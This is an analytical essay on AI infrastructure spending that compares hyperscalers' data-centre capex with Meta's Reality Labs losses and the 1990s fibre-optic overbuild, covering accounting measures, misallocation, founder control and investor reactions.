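# Meta's metaverse losses and the 1990s fibre overbuild as precedents for judging AI infrastructure spending

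## The spending being compared and what capital misallocation means

A few American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for artificial intelligence. The money goes to buildings, power supply and the chips that run AI models, which are the largest expense. Nobody knows yet whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost. People often judge this spending by comparing it with earlier spending that went wrong, and two cases come up repeatedly. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has lost more than $80 billion on virtual reality and the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds in which it expected people to work and play. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid so much fibre-optic cable across the United States that much of it went unused for over a decade.

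Commentators usually take the Meta case to show that a rich company can spend heavily for years on a product few people want, and that its next big investment therefore deserves suspicion. They usually take the fibre case to show that builders can be right about a technology and still ruin themselves by building too much too soon.

### Three programmes and their size

Meta keeps its headsets, smart glasses and metaverse software in a division called Reality Labs. Commentators quote the division's operating loss, which is the amount by which a business's running costs, including research staff, exceed its revenue in a period. In 2025 Reality Labs took in $2.2 billion and lost $19.2 billion (Meta, 2026), so it cost about $21.4 billion to run. The loss had grown every year. Meta reported losses of $6.6 billion for 2020 and $10.2 billion for 2021 at the time, and its 2023 results gave $13.7 billion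 for 2022 and $16.1 billion for 2023. The loss reached $17.7 billion in 2024. The losses from 2020 to 2025 add up to $83.6 billion. The figure of "approximately $80 billion" that Fortune (2026) gave in May starts in late 2020, when Meta began to publish the division's results separately. Reality Labs lost another $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (TechSpot, 2026) and $4.13 billion in the third (Output Lag, 2026). Counted from the last quarter of 2020, its losses had reached nearly $92 billion by the end of September 2026.

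Companies including the long-distance carrier WorldCom and newcomers such as Level 3, Global Crossing and Qwest spent over $100 billion on fibre networks between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), an article on a communications engineers' blog. The article also puts the spending at around 1% of US GDP over half a decade, which is consistent with the first figure only if it means 1% of a single year's GDP, spread over several years. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a wider measure by the economist Mark Doms, in which the total capital spending of publicly traded US telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre was still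 dark, meaning that it carried no signal, according to Smith (2025) in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*.

AI spending is usually measured as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, cables and chips and charged against profit over several years. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years reports a cost of $2 billion a year. The same sum spent on research salaries would reduce profit immediately, so wasted research money shows up in the accounts straight away, as it did at Reality Labs. A data centre without customers can look tolerable in the accounts for some time, until the company writes it off.

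Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are the largest "hyperscalers", companies that run computing centres at the greatest scale. Their combined capital expenditure (capex) in 2025 was about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, which add up to as much as $740 billion. In February the four companies were forecasting only about $650 billion, according to *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Meta (2026) raised its own range from $115–135 billion in January to $130–145 billion in July. Since 2023 the four have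 spent $1.1 trillion on capex, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

These totals overstate AI spending by an unknown amount. Cloud companies do not separate AI from ordinary work such as web hosting and databases, and the ordinary work probably still brings in most cloud revenue, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

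By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that have yet to begin, some of them running for 30 years, make up $1.3 trillion of this, and orders for equipment, energy and other things make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The count is rough. It includes content deals at Alphabet and Amazon and consumer hardware for Reality Labs, so the AI total contains a little of the spending that critics compare it with. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, notes that it excludes existing leases and debt. The total also can't simply be added to the capex figures, because an order for chips is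 a commitment today and becomes capex when the chips arrive.

Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a second figure of about $3 trillion, which is Morgan Stanley's count of off-balance-sheet commitments (promises that do not yet appear as debts in the accounts) at seven companies, including Nvidia. Morgan Stanley also found an estimated $770 billion of debts and leases that do appear in the accounts. The two $3 trillion counts cover different companies, so their similarity does not confirm either one.

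| | Meta's Reality Labs | Fibre-optic networks | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spent | One company | Many US telecom companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta; with Oracle for commitments |
| On what | Headsets, smart glasses, metaverse software | Long-distance cable and the equipment to run it | Buildings, power, chips; some spending unrelated to AI |
| What the figure measures | Operating loss | Capex | Capex, and commitments to future spending |
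| How much | $83.6 billion | Over $100 billion | About $410 billion, then up to $740 billion planned; over $3 trillion committed |
| Years | 2020–2025 | Late 1990s to 2000 | 2025, then 2026; commitments run up to 30 years |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.06% in 2025; all six years together, 0.3% of one year's GDP | About 1% of one year's GDP; all telecom capex was 1.2% in 2000 | 1.3% in 2025; up to 2.3% in 2026 |

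The percentages use rounded US GDP figures of $10 trillion for 2000, $31 trillion for 2025 and $32 trillion for 2026. Reality Labs is the smallest case on every measure. At their planned rate for 2026, the four hyperscalers would spend as much in about six weeks as Reality Labs lost in six years.

The gap between AI and fibre depends more on how spending is measured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote in November that AI investment dwarfed the first investment in internet infrastructure, and in dollars it did. As a share of the economy, though, the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 was close to the whole telecom industry's at its peak. Their plans for 2026 would take it to nearly double that peak. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was larger than either by this measure, at over 7% of the country's GDP, according to IEEE ComSoc.

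A ratio of spending to GDP also doesn't measure how much the spending adds to GDP. The hyperscalers build worldwide, and much of the hardware they install in the United States is made in Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the boom gave an outsized boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025, but that its contribution to American output was much smaller once they subtracted imports.

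### What counts as misallocation

Morningstar's analyst note *Meta Earnings* describes Reality Labs as a "misallocation of capital" that has left investors doubting Meta's AI plans. Economists use the phrase more strictly, to mean putting resources to a use worth less than their best alternative use. An investment's profit or loss doesn't settle whether capital was misallocated, because the comparison is with a use that never happened. Commentators who use the term tend to conflate three questions: whether investors lose money, whether society would have gained more from another use of the resources, and whether the decision was a bad one given what people knew at the time.

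Whether investors lose money is the easiest question to settle, because it only requires comparing what they put in with what they got back, adjusted for the time they waited. By Smith's figures, shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, so investors who bought at the top and sold at the bottom lost almost all their money.

The return to society can be higher or lower than the return to investors. Marciniak notes that networks that bankrupted their builders became part of the later internet, so their users gained from money that others had lost. Conversely, a profitable data centre may use resources that others needed more. Data centres drew 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the grid connections and engineers that serve them cannot serve housing or electric transport at the same time, which economists call an opportunity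 cost. Marciniak adds that this does not make the data centres worth less than the alternatives. Judging that requires naming a realistic alternative and comparing the two, which few people who talk about wasted AI spending have tried.

Whether a decision was bad depends on what the people making it could have known, and the outcome is a poor guide to that. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of returning $80 billion, and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 0.2 × $80 billion, or $16 billion, so it is worth funding for any company that can survive losing the $10 billion, even though it fails four times in five. At any chance of success above 12.5%, the expected return exceeds the cost, even if failure is much more likely than success.

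An outsider who sees only the failure learns very little about whether the project was a good bet. Suppose the true chance of success was either 20%, which made the project a good bet, or 5%, which made it a bad one with an expected return of $4 billion. The chance of failure was then either 80% or 95%. An outsider who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after the failure, put the chance that the project was a bad bet at 54%. To judge it better, the outsider has to look at the forecasts and evidence the company had at the time.

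Companies also fund large programmes in instalments, and each instalment is a new decision. If half of the $10 billion is gone and the chance of success has dropped to 5%, the remaining $5 billion has an expected payoff of $4 billion, so the company should stop, even if starting was sensible. Reality Labs' losses came over six years in which Meta could see its own sales, so a defence of the spending in 2020 does not automatically apply to the spending in 2025.

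### What an argument from precedent has to establish

Anyone who predicts that AI spending will be wasted, as spending on fibre or the metaverse was, is arguing from precedent. They have to show that AI spending shares the feature that caused the earlier waste, and they must not have chosen the precedent because it failed.

Many successful projects were also large and exciting, so size and excitement alone don't make fibre or Reality Labs a useful precedent for AI. The fibre builders relied on badly wrong forecasts of internet traffic and built far more capacity than customers would pay for. Reality Labs made a product that sold too little to justify its cost. These causes help show which differences from AI spending matter. IEEE ComSoc and Marciniak both stress that today's hyperscalers earn far more cash than the fibre builders did. That affects who goes bankrupt if the plans fail, but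 it doesn't bring customers to an empty data centre, so it cannot by itself answer a critic who expects too few of them. Both sources also mention how quickly AI chips lose their value. This difference counts against AI, because idle fibre could still be used years later, while an idle chip will be out of date before its customers turn up.

The choice of precedent gets less attention than it should. IEEE ComSoc lists canals, electricity and railroads as bubbles that burst, in which a rush of investors led to overbuilding and then giant losses. Such a list can't show how often big building programmes fail, because it leaves out the profitable ones. A fairer sample would include the hyperscalers' own earlier data centres for cloud computing, a market of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 65%, according to figures that Carpinelli and colleagues cite. The metaverse and fibre failures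 can still point to a mechanism worth checking for in AI, such as an untested forecast, but they can't show how likely AI spending is to fail.

Meta's record shows how much the choice of precedent matters. In the note that condemns Reality Labs, Morningstar also credits Meta's AI investments with better ad targeting, and reports a 10% rise in ad prices that came mostly from ads performing better. Reality Labs and these AI investments are both precedents for Meta's further spending on AI, but the AI investments, which worked, are more similar to it.

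## What Meta's $80 billion of losses paid for

News reports published between October 2025 and July 2026 put Reality Labs' total losses at $70 billion to $88 billion. The totals are all sums of the same quarterly operating losses, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods. It is much harder to say how much of the money went on the metaverse, because the division also makes smart glasses and does long-range research.

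### Adding up the losses

The table lists the losses, with running totals from January 2020 and from October 2020. The annual figures come from Outlook Respawn's *Meta Retains Optimism in VR After Reality Labs Loses $83.6 Billion* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 figures match Meta's own results.

Each published total fits one of the two columns. AllMind AI's *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter* reported "$70 billion since late 2020", while The Blaze counted $77 billion from the start of 2020. 404 Media's *RIP Metaverse, an $80 Billion Dumpster Fire Nobody Wanted* appeared in March 2026, when losses counted from the later starting date were $79 billion.

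| Period | Loss ($bn) | Total since January 2020 | Total since October 2020 | Published total that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 2.1 | |
| 2021 | 10.2 | 16.8 | 12.3 | |
| 2022 | 13.7 | 30.5 | 26.0 | |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 46.7 | 42.1 | |
| 2024 | 17.7 | 64.4 | 59.9 | |
| January–September 2025 | 13.2 | 77.6 | 73.0 | $77bn (The Blaze); over $70bn (AllMind AI) |
| October–December 2025 | 6.0 | 83.6 | 79.1 | $83.6bn (Outlook Respawn); $80bn (404 Media) |
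| January–March 2026 | 4.0 | 87.6 | 83.1 | |
| April–June 2026 | 4.6 | 92.2 | 87.7 | $88bn (TechSpot) |
| July–September 2026 | 4.1 | 96.3 | 91.8 | |

Rounding causes the small mismatches between rows. The totals from the two starting dates differ by about $4.5 billion, the amount the division lost in the first nine months of 2020. Neither total includes anything Meta spent before 2020, such as its 2014 purchase of the headset maker Oculus.

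Output Lag reports that Meta expects to lose $18–19 billion on the division in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, after which Zuckerberg expects it to move towards profit. If those forecasts hold, total losses since January 2020 will reach about $117 billion by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Zuckerberg expected that year's loss to match the 2025 loss and to be the peak, but under the newer forecast losses peaked in 2025.

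All these totals are net of sales, so Meta spent more than they show. Reality Labs had $11.8 billion in sales from 2020 to 2025, according to Outlook Respawn. Adding that to the losses gives operating costs of about $95 billion over the six years, or roughly $8 for every $1 of sales.

### How much of it was metaverse spending

The Blaze presented the $77 billion as the cost of Meta's metaverse strategy, and the economist Dean Baker has used the same figure. Peter Kafka objected in Business Insider that not all of the losses came from metaverse spending, and the range of Reality Labs' work supports him.

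Meta defines the division as its "virtual and augmented reality related consumer hardware, software, and content". That covers four rather different things:

- Quest headsets, which replace the wearer's view with a virtual scene and which people use largely for games.
- Horizon Worlds, the social platform where users meet in virtual spaces. It is the closest thing Meta has built to the metaverse as most people understand the word.
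- Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant and do not put the wearer in a virtual world at all.
- Research towards augmented-reality glasses, which would overlay images on the wearer's ordinary view.

According to UploadVR's *Meta CFO* (2026), "much" of the loss is spending on the last of these. UploadVR, a specialist site for virtual-reality enthusiasts, gives no figure.

Meta's accounts don't supply one either. They give a single revenue figure and a single loss for the whole division. Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that sales of the glasses more than tripled in 2025. The division's revenue rose by only 3%, because Quest sales fell by roughly as much as glasses sales grew, but an outsider can't tell how large either change was.

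Meta's 2026 budget is the best clue to what the losses paid for. The company planned to put about 70% of Reality Labs' operating expenses into wearables such as glasses, and about 30% into virtual reality and Horizon. In January, Meta expected the division's 2026 loss to be similar to its 2025 loss. If operating expenses also stayed at their 2025 level of $21.4 billion, virtual reality and Horizon would get about $6.4 billion.

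The 2025 figure must have been higher, because finance chief Susan Li said in January that Meta was "meaningfully reducing" this spending. Press reports in December had described cuts of up to 30% to parts of the division. If Meta cut all its virtual-reality and Horizon spending by the full 30%, it spent about $9.2 billion on them in 2025. A cut of up to 30% would mean that virtual reality and Horizon took between 30% and 43% of the division's costs that year. This rough estimate relies on a plan and press reports, but it suggests that most of the 2025 loss had little to do with virtual worlds.

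Applying the same share to earlier years would be a mistake, because Meta moved money from virtual reality to glasses as the glasses started to sell. Virtual reality may well have taken a larger share in 2021 or 2022. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $83.6 billion went on the metaverse.

Meta was cutting virtual reality but still expected the division's losses to stay the same. Android Central (2026) went further and concluded that virtual reality could not have been the reason for the heavy spending. That doesn't follow, because losses can stay level if Meta spends the savings on glasses, and Li said that it was increasing its investment there. Meta could still have been spending billions of dollars a year on virtual reality.

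Kafka's objection also doesn't change the size of the loss, since Meta has not yet recovered the money it spent on glasses, whatever the research may be worth later. But it does change the lesson for AI. Sales of the glasses tripled in a year, so the critics' description of Reality Labs as $80 billion spent on a product nobody wanted fits Horizon Worlds but not the glasses. The spending on glasses is an unfinished bet on a growing product, and it has more in common with Meta's AI spending than Horizon Worlds does.

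But the press took the metaverse label from Meta, which had renamed the whole company after the idea. Fortune (2022) described Reality Labs as "the unit devoted to VR and the metaverse". Meta began to stress the glasses once they were selling better than the headsets.

### What happened to Horizon Worlds

Zuckerberg renamed Facebook to Meta in 2021 and predicted that a billion people would use the metaverse within a decade, according to Aftermath's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Never Right*. Horizon Worlds was the main product meant to bring them in.

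Horizon never came close to a billion users. *The $80 Billion Reckoning* (2026) gives a peak of 300,000, or 0.03% of that number. This figure deserves some caution because Meta's 2025 results give no number for Horizon, which leaves little to check it against. The results do report that 3.58 billion people used Meta's apps each day in December. Even if Horizon's true peak was ten times higher, it would have reached fewer than one in a thousand of those people.

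By the end of 2025 Meta had largely stopped talking about the metaverse. Fortune (2025) reported in December that executives had not used the word once on their latest earnings call. Zuckerberg had asked for budget cuts at Reality Labs, and that month Meta confirmed it was moving some of its investment from the metaverse to AI glasses and other wearables.

Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company's Reality Labs Division* (2026) reported the planned job cuts on 12 January 2026, and Meta carried them out within days. It closed three game studios it had bought, Sanzaru Games, Twisted Pixel Games and Armature Studio. It also laid off staff at a fourth, Camouflaj, and cancelled the sequel to that studio's *Batman: Arkham Shadow*. Meta had also expected people to work in virtual reality, and it gave up on much of that too. It announced the end of Horizon Workrooms, its software for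 virtual meetings, and stopped offering Quest headsets to businesses.

Horizon Worlds survived this round, but with a different purpose. On the January earnings call, Zuckerberg spoke of "making Horizon a massive success on mobile". When a Barclays analyst asked about the plan, he said that people always move to the richest format available, from text to photos to video, and that something more immersive would come next. He still believed in the original idea but no longer expected people to put on a headset for it.

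In March Meta announced that it would close the virtual-reality version of Horizon Worlds and keep the phone version. *The $80 Billion Reckoning* gives June 2026 as the closing date. Meta then partly reversed the decision, so articles announcing the end of Horizon Worlds were exaggerated, but Meta had clearly stopped treating it as the future of the company.

Headsets have fared somewhat better. Meta still makes them, although Quest sales fell again in the third quarter of 2026 and cut the division's revenue by 6%. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would release new virtual-reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". The next device is a pair of light VR glasses, due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. Meta is promoting them as a personal cinema, a courtside seat at sports events and a workspace, none of which needs a shared virtual world.

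According to leaked memos from December 2025 described by UploadVR, Meta planned to stop subsidising its next gaming headset and charge more for it. If Meta has been selling Quest headsets below cost, part of the $80 billion went to customers as a discount, and Quest sales overstate how many people would have bought a headset at full price.

### Why the losses can't be compared directly with AI capex

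The hyperscalers plan capex of up to $740 billion for 2026, about nine times the $83.6 billion that Reality Labs lost over six years. This ratio gives only a rough sense of how much larger the AI bet is, because it compares capital spending with losses.

One problem with the comparison is that Reality Labs' loss is calculated after subtracting its costs from its sales, while data centre capex is reported without subtracting any revenue. Using Reality Labs' running costs of $95 billion instead of its loss would fix this part of the comparison.

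Timing is a bigger problem. Research and staff costs reduce profit at once, while the cost of a data centre reaches the accounts gradually, in yearly charges called depreciation. Meta's results for 2025 show how much this matters:

| Meta in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Reality Labs' operating loss | 19.2 |
| Capex, whole company | 72.2 |
| Depreciation and amortisation, whole company | 18.6 |

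In 2025, Meta's capex was nearly four times the loss at Reality Labs. Yet depreciation on everything the company owned, including equipment from earlier years, reduced profit by slightly less than Reality Labs did, because most of the cost of the data centres had not yet been charged against profit. Judged only by its effect on that year's profit, the metaverse division therefore appears to cost Meta as much as all its data centres.

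The size of the later charges depends on how long the equipment lasts. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta expects capex of $135–145 billion in 2026. If Meta spent $140 billion and spread the cost over ten years, it would charge $14 billion a year, less than Reality Labs lost in 2025. Over five years it would charge $28 billion a year, considerably more than that loss. If the equipment became worthless before it had earned anything, Meta would lose the whole $140 billion.

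Capex also excludes much of what Meta spends on AI, including researchers' pay, electricity and computing power rented from other companies. News reports sometimes overstate AI spending. Android Central wrote that Meta would spend $162–169 billion on AI infrastructure and development in 2026, but that was Meta's forecast for all its expenses, including legal costs and Reality Labs.

Some comparisons between the two are valid, because money saved on Reality Labs can be spent on AI, and Gerut reports that Meta will move it there. If the division's loss falls from $18–19 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2027, that frees $3–4 billion a year. Meta's capex was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a year's savings would cover only about nine days of capex at that rate.

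A fair comparison of Reality Labs and AI would set Meta's total spending on each, including staff and running costs, against the money each has brought in. By the end of 2025, Meta had spent $95 billion on Reality Labs and got back $11.8 billion. It publishes no equivalent figures for AI. Most of its AI costs fall under Family of Apps, the part of the company that contains Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and so does the extra advertising revenue that AI brings in. Meta reports the loss at Reality Labs separately each quarter, so investors can follow it. A loss on AI would have no separate line in the accounts, and growth in advertising could cover it for some time.

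## Why Meta could keep spending, and what investors infer about its AI plans

Investors could follow Reality Labs' losses every quarter but could not stop them. Meta paid for the division out of its advertising profits, Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, and no lender or customer had to approve the plan. Critics of Meta's AI spending fear that the same arrangement will let the company waste a much larger sum.

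### How the metaverse spending escaped a veto

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The business is profitable enough to absorb a very large failure. In the third quarter of 2025, Reality Labs lost $4.4 billion, or 18% of the roughly $24.9 billion operating profit earned by the rest of the company, and Meta still made an operating profit of $20.5 billion. It also had $10.6 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations after capital expenditure) that quarter.

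Meta's Class A shares, which anyone can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares, which make up most of Zuckerberg's holding, carry ten. He owns about 13.4% of the company but controls 60.6% of the votes, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, so he can choose every director. In October 2026 his holding companies used 316 million Class B shares to approve a change to Meta's charter, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders. Those were about one in eight of Meta's shares but carried 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need any other shareholder's approval.

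Most large projects also need a commitment from someone outside the company. A property developer needs a bank, and often needs tenants who will sign before construction starts. Reality Labs needed neither a lender nor customers who committed in advance, so weak headset sales increased its loss but didn't cut off its funding.

Unhappy shareholders could still sell, as they did in 2022, when doubts about Meta's spending helped push its shares down 77% from their 2021 peak, according to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives. The fall made Zuckerberg poorer but could not force him out, and Reality Labs' loss grew in each of the next three years.

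### The free-cash-flow argument and the case for founder control

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen explained why companies with plenty of cash tend to waste some of it. He defined free cash flow as the cash left once a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would do better to receive this cash and invest it elsewhere. Managers often prefer to keep it because a larger company brings them more power and pay, and spending the company's own cash spares them scrutiny from outside investors.

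Suppose a company has $50 billion in cash but good projects for only $30 billion. Its managers put the other $20 billion into a project that earns 4%, or $0.8 billion a year, forever. That income is worth $8 billion to shareholders who could earn 10% elsewhere, so the managers have destroyed $12 billion of value even though the project never makes a loss.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which was rich in cash after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when the returns no longer justified it, and they bought unrelated businesses. Jensen's remedies were debt, which takes cash out of managers' hands through interest payments, and takeovers, which allow a new owner to replace the managers. Zuckerberg's votes rule out a takeover of Meta.

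Jensen's free cash flow differs from the figure companies report. If Meta spent all its spare cash on a bad data centre, it would report zero free cash flow, but Jensen's definition would still include the money spent on the data centre. A company can therefore report little free cash flow and still be wasting money.

The argument fits Reality Labs well, but it explains only how bad projects survive, not how to identify them. The case for founder control starts from the same difficulty. Shareholders know less than managers, so they may cancel a good ten-year project because its early results look just like those of a bad one. A founder they can't dismiss can keep such a project going. Zuckerberg also has more to lose than most hired managers, since his 13.4% share of the $83.6 billion that Reality Labs lost from 2020 to 2025 comes to about $11 billion. The same control protected Meta's AI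 work on ad targeting, which paid off.

This is a better reason for starting Reality Labs than for continuing it after years of weak headset sales. If Zuckerberg was being stubborn, other shareholders bore 87% of the cost and could not outvote him.

### The comparison with AI

The metaverse comparison spread on Wall Street after Meta reported its results in October 2025. The company expected capex of up to $72 billion that year and "notably larger" spending in 2026. Some of the money was for Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new group that aims to build AI more capable than people. Jason Helfstein, an analyst at Oppenheimer, downgraded the shares and wrote that this investment "despite unknown revenue opportunity" mirrored the metaverse spending of 2021 and 2022. Molla reports in *Analysts lower Meta price targets* that Benchmark also downgraded the shares and six other banks cut their price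 targets. The shares fell almost 17% in four days, cutting Meta's market value by $307 billion.

Tiffany Wade, a portfolio manager at Columbia Threadneedle, told Bloomberg that Meta seemed to be going back to "overspending on things that are frivolous". Wade considered AI less of a long shot than the metaverse, but said both were long projects with no immediate payback and an unclear return. Stefan Slowinski of BNP Paribas worried about how Meta would recover hundreds of billions of dollars in capex. Because Meta has no large business selling to other companies, he thought it could do so only through more advertising. He expected Meta to succeed, but slowly.

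When Meta raised its capex forecast again in July 2026, Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told the BBC that the company was "once again spending ahead of proven product demand". Tangermann (2026) quotes the remark and agrees with it in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*.

David Katz, chief investment officer of Matrix Asset Advisors, called the 2025 fall in Meta's shares "baffling". Katz accepted that the metaverse had failed and that Zuckerberg faced little accountability, but saw a "much clearer roadmap" from AI to higher profits.

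Meta's advertising results support Katz. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertising revenue rose by $13 billion, more than Reality Labs' total sales over six years.

Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the revenue increase came from AI, but it would have to be more than half just to cover the depreciation on Meta's 2026 capex. An extra $13 billion a quarter is $52 billion a year, and the capex would add about $28 billion a year in depreciation if the equipment lasts five years. Meta would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and it would need further revenue growth to cover its 2027 capex.

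Katz and Helfstein could both be right, because they were also talking about different kinds of AI. The systems that choose ads and posts already earn money, while the superintelligence work had no product to sell when Helfstein wrote. Meta doesn't report its capex separately for the two, so investors can't tell how much of it depends on the riskier superintelligence work.

Bloomberg also pointed to Meta's return on invested capital, which compares a company's profit with all the money invested in it. This was 25% in the third quarter of 2025, well above its level in 2023. But the figure is an average over the whole company, so it can stay high even when a new business is worthless, if the older business is very profitable. For example, if a company earns 32% on $200 billion, or $64 billion a year, and then spends $50 billion on data centres that earn nothing, its average return is still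 25.6%.

Meta's return fell from nearly 32% to 25% in one quarter. The 25% figure is weak evidence about the return on new AI spending, because many of the new data centres were unfinished and a one-off tax charge of $15.9 billion may explain much of the fall.

Investors have reacted badly to most of Meta's capex forecasts since then:

| Results published | Capex in the quarter | Capex forecast | Share price |
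|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $19.4bn | Up to $72bn for 2025; "notably larger" in 2026 | Down almost 17% in four days |
| April 2026 | $19.8bn | $125–145bn for 2026 | Down over 10% in a day |
| July 2026 | $31.0bn | $130–145bn for 2026 | Down over 11% in five days |
| October 2026 | $34.9bn | $135–145bn for 2026 | Up over 5% after hours, then down 3% the next morning |

In April Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion and lost about $175 billion of market value, according to the Miami Herald's *JPMorgan downgrades Meta stock* (2026). Even if investors expected all of the extra $10 billion to be wasted, that would not explain a fall that large, so they were probably lowering their expectations of the returns from several years of spending. Doug Anmuth, the JPMorgan analyst who downgraded the shares the next morning, expected capital spending to reach $202 billion in 2027.

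The October 2026 reaction is harder to interpret. Technology shares in general fell about 2% the morning after Meta's results, so little of Meta's 3% fall was specific to the company.

### Zuckerberg's defence

On the Access podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg responded to the charge of overspending, as Lazarus (2025) reports in *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*. He accepted that the AI boom might end in a collapse, as the railway and dot-com booms did. He said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that being late was the larger risk. If superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has built for five, he argued, the company will miss what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He added that Meta would survive even if AI disappointed.

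The claim is testable in principle. Let *L* be the money Meta wastes if it builds too early, *D* the profit it loses if it builds too late, and *p* the chance that the technology arrives on the early date. Building early is the better bet if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose *L* is $200 billion and a successful AI product would earn Meta $50 billion a year. If Meta arrives two years late but then catches up fully, it loses $100 billion, and building early makes sense only if *p* is above 67%. If being late shuts Meta out permanently, Meta loses $50 billion a year, which is worth $500 billion at a 10% discount rate, and *p* only has to exceed 29%. Zuckerberg's defence therefore depends on how large the first mover's advantage is and how long it lasts.

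Zuckerberg has some reason to fear being shut out. Meta never owned a successful phone system and, as the title of Wallace (2026) puts it, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*. Phones are hard to displace because apps and habits grow up around them, and an AI assistant that knows its user well might be hard to displace too.

But Meta's own record in AI suggests that a company can recover from a delay of a year or two. Its Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, after which Zuckerberg rebuilt the team under Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of the data company Scale AI. Eighteen months later Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model at what it calls the frontier. The recovery needed a great deal of computing power, so it does not show that Meta could have caught up without building. Cheeky Pint's interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, *Muse Wonder* (2026), includes a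 segment titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". If AI is not winner-take-all, the cost of being late in the example above is closer to $100 billion than to $500 billion.

The defence is stronger if Meta can use surplus data centres for something else. If it recovered half of the $200 billion by using them to improve its ads, the required chance would fall from 67% to 50% if Meta could catch up, and from 29% to 17% if it could not.

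In the same interview, Zuckerberg said that in late 2025, when Meta was about to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" before anyone had seen the new models, he asked Wang whether they would work. Wang answered that it was not clear at all, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

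The headline on Dina's article goes too far. Zuckerberg gave a rough figure for a planned commitment, and Meta's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was about $86 billion. Committing money without being sure of the result also doesn't make a project a bad bet.

Meta's later actions are more worrying. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that progress on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, had not sped up as he expected. Meta raised the lower end of its capex forecast that month. A company that treated each instalment of spending as a new decision would have needed a good reason to do this, such as stronger evidence of demand elsewhere. Higher prices for chips and construction, the explanation Li gave in April, may account for some of the year's increases.

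In September, Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in the United States. It reached 10 million users in six weeks, according to Zuckerberg (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*). Horizon Worlds reportedly peaked at 300,000, so it already looks wrong to describe AI as another product nobody wants. But 10 million is only 0.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day, and Muse needs a lot of computing for each user. Wallace also warns that Muse could disrupt Meta's main business, because people who let an agent do their shopping may see fewer ads.

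### Meta now needs other people's money

Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, but its operating profit fell 37%, to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). A $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement caused the fall. Without it, profit would have grown only 11%, because other costs rose faster than revenue.

Free cash flow was worse, falling from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in a year. The $15.5 billion increase in capex more than explains the drop. To reach its forecast for the year, Meta would have to spend another $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter. That is at least 65% of the revenue it expects for the period, and a greater strain on its finances than Reality Labs ever caused.

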